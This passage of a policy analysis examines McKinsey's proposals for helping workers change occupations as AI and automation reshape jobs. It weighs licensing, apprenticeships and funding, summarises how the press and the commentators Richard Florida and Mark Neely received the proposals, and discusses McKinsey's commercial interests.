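| Drop degree requirements that no law imposes, and test applicants instead | Fewer openings, but nobody spends years on a degree for a job that disappears | Helps capable people who lack a degree | Do it now |
| Cut unnecessary training hours for licenses | Speeds entry into healthcare and the trades | Saves workers time and lost pay | Do it now |
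| Make credentials short and stackable | Limits what a worker loses if a job disappears | Suits people who can't stop earning | Do it now, for certificates that employers value |
| Publish graduates' earnings | Past earnings may mislead | Steers students away from weak courses | Do it now, with recent figures |
| Build apprenticeships for existing staff | Risky for office work | Useful where skilled workers are scarce | Depends on the occupation and length |
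| Design courses around growing occupations | The list may be wrong before students finish | Works if colleges keep updating the list | Depends on the forecast |
| Subsidize retraining and give companies tax breaks | Can't create jobs that aren't there | Partly pays for training that would happen anyway | Depends on the forecast |

Abolishing a license to let more people into a job, unlike cutting the training hours, might also open the job to software. Where the law requires a licensed person, an employer can't hand the whole job to software, however good the software is. If many office jobs disappeared at once, legislators might want to keep such rules for a while, even ones that do little for safety. That would protect license holders at their customers' expense, so it is a poor reason to keep a license if change turns out to be slow.

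Whether apprenticeships would still help depends mainly on how long the employer has to wait for a return. The median employer in the federal program had yet to recover $16,800 of its costs when training ended. A company that expects software to take over project coordination within three years has little reason to spend that much training a coordinator, though it might still train an electrician. In programs of a year or less, the median cost was about $7,500, so an employer would lose less by training someone for the wrong job.

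Colleges could rely less on forecasts by planning courses around this year's vacancies instead of projections for 2035, and by keeping courses short enough that the vacancies still exist when students finish. Neely says training for a winding pathway takes up to two years, which is longer than the AI Futures Project's forecast of the time left before AI can probably replace human AI researchers. A college could split such a course so that the first three months qualify students for a job they can take immediately, and those who want more training can come back.

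Public funding for retraining is the hardest proposal to judge, because the same grant can be a good investment in McKinsey's central case and nearly useless in a severe one. If there are fewer jobs than workers, training mostly affects who gets hired, and those who don't will need income support. Grants for short courses are reasonable in either case, since some hospitals and builders will be hiring for at least a few years. A ten-year tax break for corporate training would commit the government to one forecast. Congress could instead pass it for two or three years and then decide whether to renew it.

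## How did the press and commentators receive the proposals?

Journalists led with the forecast, especially its estimate that 11 million people may have to change occupation. A few writers reported one or two of the proposals, usually briefly. Economists and the human-resources trade press do not appear to have examined them in detail.

The fullest list of the proposals in the press is in a Fortune commentary by Kutcher and Catlin. Both are senior partners at McKinsey, so the article is the firm's own case for the proposals and is not evidence of how others received them.

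### News coverage

Scripps News, whose stories also run on local television stations' websites, published two pieces on the day the report came out. The first was Broderick's (2026) *AI could force 11 million Americans into new careers by 2035*. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) followed later that afternoon, with a summary that describes the report as mapping which jobs are shrinking, which are growing and who will find it hardest to move between them. Its opening sentence also gives the range of 6 million to 16 million, which helps because 11 million alone sounds much more certain. Neither Broderick's headline nor the *Interactive* summary mentions a remedy.

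Both headlines present AI as the cause of the moves, but Ramírez and colleagues attribute the shift in jobs to a combination of AI, other automation and "broader structural trends". A reader who thinks AI is forcing 11 million people out of their careers may want the government to slow AI down, or to help only those who can prove they lost their jobs to software. McKinsey's proposals would help a clerk move to new work regardless of why the old job ended.

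Gioino's October 3 news article in Fortune opened with the 36 million jobs lost and 41 million gained, then discussed the difficulty of moving workers from the lost jobs to the new ones. It explained the two obstacles that matter most for the proposals, credentials and skill gaps, and added distance as a third.

Gioino also mentions a finding from the report that received little attention elsewhere. Americans now change employers less often than they did around the turn of the century, although the pandemic briefly reversed the decline. This makes it harder to find a new job, because fewer people leave vacancies. But it also makes training less risky for employers, since rivals are less likely to hire trained workers away. If the trend continues, it strengthens the case for apprenticeships for existing staff.

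Fortune's newsletter for finance chiefs covered the proposals in more detail on October 12, the day after the magazine ran Kutcher and Catlin's commentary. Estrada relays the proposal that companies widen their pool of applicants by rethinking which qualifications are essential and giving more weight to proven skills and experience. She also relays the proposal that they track what happens to their workers as well as what AI saves. The column leaves out apprenticeships and McKinsey's proposals for states, colleges and governments. That is a reasonable choice for its readers, who can change a company's hiring rules but not a state's licensing law.

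Estrada then asks those readers what the business does with the time that AI frees. Employees could use it to improve customer service, develop new ideas or take on more complex work, or the company could spend fewer hours on the same tasks.

That question may matter more than any of the proposals, because the answer affects how many people have to move. In the imaginary economy with two occupations, employers stopped needing 38 percent of the automated hours, and 11 million people had to leave their occupation. If employers found other uses for more of the time and that share fell to 30 percent, automation would remove about 15.8 million jobs from the shrinking occupation instead of 20 million. Growth would still add 9 million, so only about 6.8 million people would have to leave. Though invented, the example shows how much finance chiefs could reduce the need for retraining. But they would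 need a commercial reason, and a company with no unmet demand for its services may not have one.

EconoTimes, which covered the November follow-up on race and place, likewise concentrated on who would have to move.

### Richard Florida on where displaced workers will go

Gioino interviewed Richard Florida, the urbanist who wrote *The Rise of the Creative Class* (2002) and was not involved in McKinsey's report. Florida expects some displacement but thinks displaced service workers will find work in "a broad bucket" of wellness jobs, from fitness and dermatology to Pilates studios. He also expects some old service jobs to turn into much better-paid wellness jobs.

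Florida's prediction partly agrees with McKinsey's forecast of growing demand for care. But a cashier who wanted a wellness job would face the same credential barriers as other workers changing occupations. Most states require a license to give skin treatments. Teaching Pilates generally doesn't require one, but studios usually want a certificate. A state could cut the training hours required for a skin treatment license, and a studio could ask Pilates applicants to teach a trial class instead of requiring a certificate. McKinsey's proposals are therefore relevant to the jobs Florida predicts, although he didn't comment on the proposals.

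The higher pay is more doubtful. Massage therapists, for example, belong to healthcare support, where McKinsey finds that nearly all jobs are low-paid. Many fitness instructors also work part-time or for themselves, so they may not qualify for unemployment insurance if people stop coming to their classes. People can easily give up Pilates when money is short, so if AI displaced many well-paid office workers, wellness businesses would lose customers just as more people wanted to work for them.

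Florida is optimistic mainly because the economy has been through such shifts before. Most Americans once worked in agriculture, and now about 1 percent do. He says manufacturing fell from 50 or 60 percent of the workforce to 5 or 6 percent. These figures overstate the fall, since manufacturing employed around two fifths of nonfarm workers at its wartime peak and still employs about 8 percent.

The direction is right, but those declines took generations. Many farmers stayed until they retired, and their children found other work. McKinsey expects its shift within about a decade, which leaves much less time for the job losses to happen through retirement. The history is good evidence that new kinds of work appear, but it is much weaker support for expecting a 50-year-old clerk to get one of the new jobs.

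Florida also thinks employers have changed what they look for. They used to hire very smart people and see who did well. Now, he told Gioino, "we're hiring to replace ourselves", which means finding people who can build the business and work with customers and colleagues. That would help applicants who are good with people, including many who have spent years in shops and restaurants. But he describes the old method as "up or out", in which employees are either promoted or leave. That system is typical of law firms and consultancies, which mostly recruit graduates, so a change in how they choose among graduates wouldn't open many jobs to shop and restaurant workers.

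Lumina Foundation's *Employers still want the degree* (2026), published on October 20, reports that employers still value degrees despite the shift toward skills-based hiring and the rise of AI. Lumina works to get more Americans through college and other training, so it has a stake in that conclusion. But the conclusion agrees with the studies of actual hiring, which found that most companies that dropped a degree requirement went on hiring much as before.

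Florida says manual work exists almost everywhere, while cognitive work tends to concentrate in big cities. By that account, a packager has a better chance of finding work in a growing occupation nearby than a small-town assistant who wants to manage projects. His examples of people who moved to Miami and Nashville are less helpful, because they went partly for the low taxes, which save a well-paid professional far more than a dishwasher.

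### Mark Neely on what employers should do

In an October 26 post, Neely, who advises companies on technology and AI governance from Sydney, argues that the net gain of 5 million jobs comforts company boards because the numbers balance. Neely writes that people "do not experience a net figure" but live through the months between the job they lose and the one they can qualify for.

Neely would point employers to the finding that many credential requirements are their own preferences. Neely calls the pathway a design problem that employers can act on, because they partly control both credentials and skill overlap.

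This is clearly right for credentials, and it is also right for skill overlap if the employer is willing to redesign the job. A company could separate the scheduling in a project manager's job from the forecasting, hire an assistant to do the scheduling, and teach them forecasting later. Employers also control pay, which Neely doesn't mention. A dishwasher thinking of becoming a home health aide might care more about a higher wage than an easier credential.

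Neely also asks employers who will fund the gap, but doesn't answer the question. Kutcher and Catlin, by contrast, want governments to contribute through subsidies and tax breaks. Asking early is useful because a company that has budgeted for software and severance, but not for training, has in effect decided that the worker or the taxpayer will pay.

Neely points out that the percentages are model outputs for the United States and would not apply them to Australia. That caution is sensible because wages, licensing law and the mix of occupations affect the pathway grades and differ between countries. An Australian employer could still use the advice, because it can check whether a degree requirement is necessary by looking at its own vacancies and staff, without McKinsey's 47 percent figure.

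### Can employers follow the advice?

Moving staff into growing roles takes information that many companies don't have. *‘Capability anxiety’ may be pulling companies down* (Moody, 2026), an article in the trade publication HR Dive, reports on a survey by the consulting firm WTW in which only 30 percent of more than 500 employers had established processes for identifying and tracking workers' skills. The article isn't about McKinsey's proposals, but it describes the companies that would have to carry them out.

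The other 70 percent could still follow some of the advice. A payroll department can count how many assistants moved into new roles without knowing their skills. To find out which assistants would make good project coordinators, though, the company would have to ask managers or test volunteers. That is manageable for ten vacancies but hard for a large company trying to match thousands of people with jobs across many divisions.

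### Does McKinsey's business undermine its advice?

McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and reorganizing workforces, so it can earn money both from the change it forecasts and from helping clients respond to it. That is a reason to be wary of its proposals, some more than others.

McKinsey's research is also connected to its projects. *Building bridges toward career opportunities for millions of Americans* describes the firm's work with Goodwill, whose local nonprofits help people train for and find jobs. The project team monitored results, tracked the cost of services, and drew on McKinsey's survey of Americans' views about barriers. The project also included a version of a program called Opportunity Accelerator for young people, with digital outreach and career coaches. Consultants learn things from such projects that they couldn't learn from a labor-market model, such as why people miss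 appointments with a coach. But McKinsey then recommends the kinds of service that it has helped to build.

The institute usually answers questions about its independence by saying that McKinsey's partners fund its research and no company or government commissions it. That rules out a client paying for a particular conclusion, but the partners still have an interest in the findings because they make their living by advising companies.

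It is hard to say which way that interest would push the forecast. Predicting many forced job moves makes companies more likely to want help, while predicting a net gain in jobs makes them more comfortable about automating. McKinsey's forecast contains both predictions, but an unbiased forecast would too if the economy were heading that way.

The interest is more likely to have influenced the choice of remedies. Kutcher and Catlin ask employers to take steps that the two say will save money, and ask governments to share the costs. McKinsey's clients would probably be less happy with some rival plans, which would change how the tax system treats automation or give workers more power to bargain over it. A reader who saw only the Fortune commentary could easily think the choice was between McKinsey's measures and doing nothing.

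Parts of the proposals are unflattering to McKinsey's clients, though. McKinsey attributes more than half of the credential requirements in growing jobs to employers' own preferences. It also wants companies to track how their workers fare, which could embarrass a company that had laid off most of its workers. McKinsey would probably have left that out if it cared only about pleasing its clients.

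McKinsey's interest also doesn't show that a proposal won't work. Dropping an unnecessary degree requirement helps a capable assistant no matter who suggested it. But McKinsey's interest does affect how much weight some of the evidence deserves. McKinsey founded Generation, the nonprofit behind the encouraging study of blind résumés, and helped write the strategy of Opportunity@Work, which reported Maryland's gains. Sigelman and colleagues' study of actual hiring found a much smaller average change, which is a better guide to what a typical company will achieve.

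McKinsey's claims deserve the least trust where nobody else has checked them. The clearest example is Kutcher and Catlin's statement that their measures cost less than hiring a credentialed outsider, which a firm selling those measures would want employers to believe. An employer could test this in one department by recording what it spends on assessing and training its own people and comparing that with the cost of its last few outside hires.
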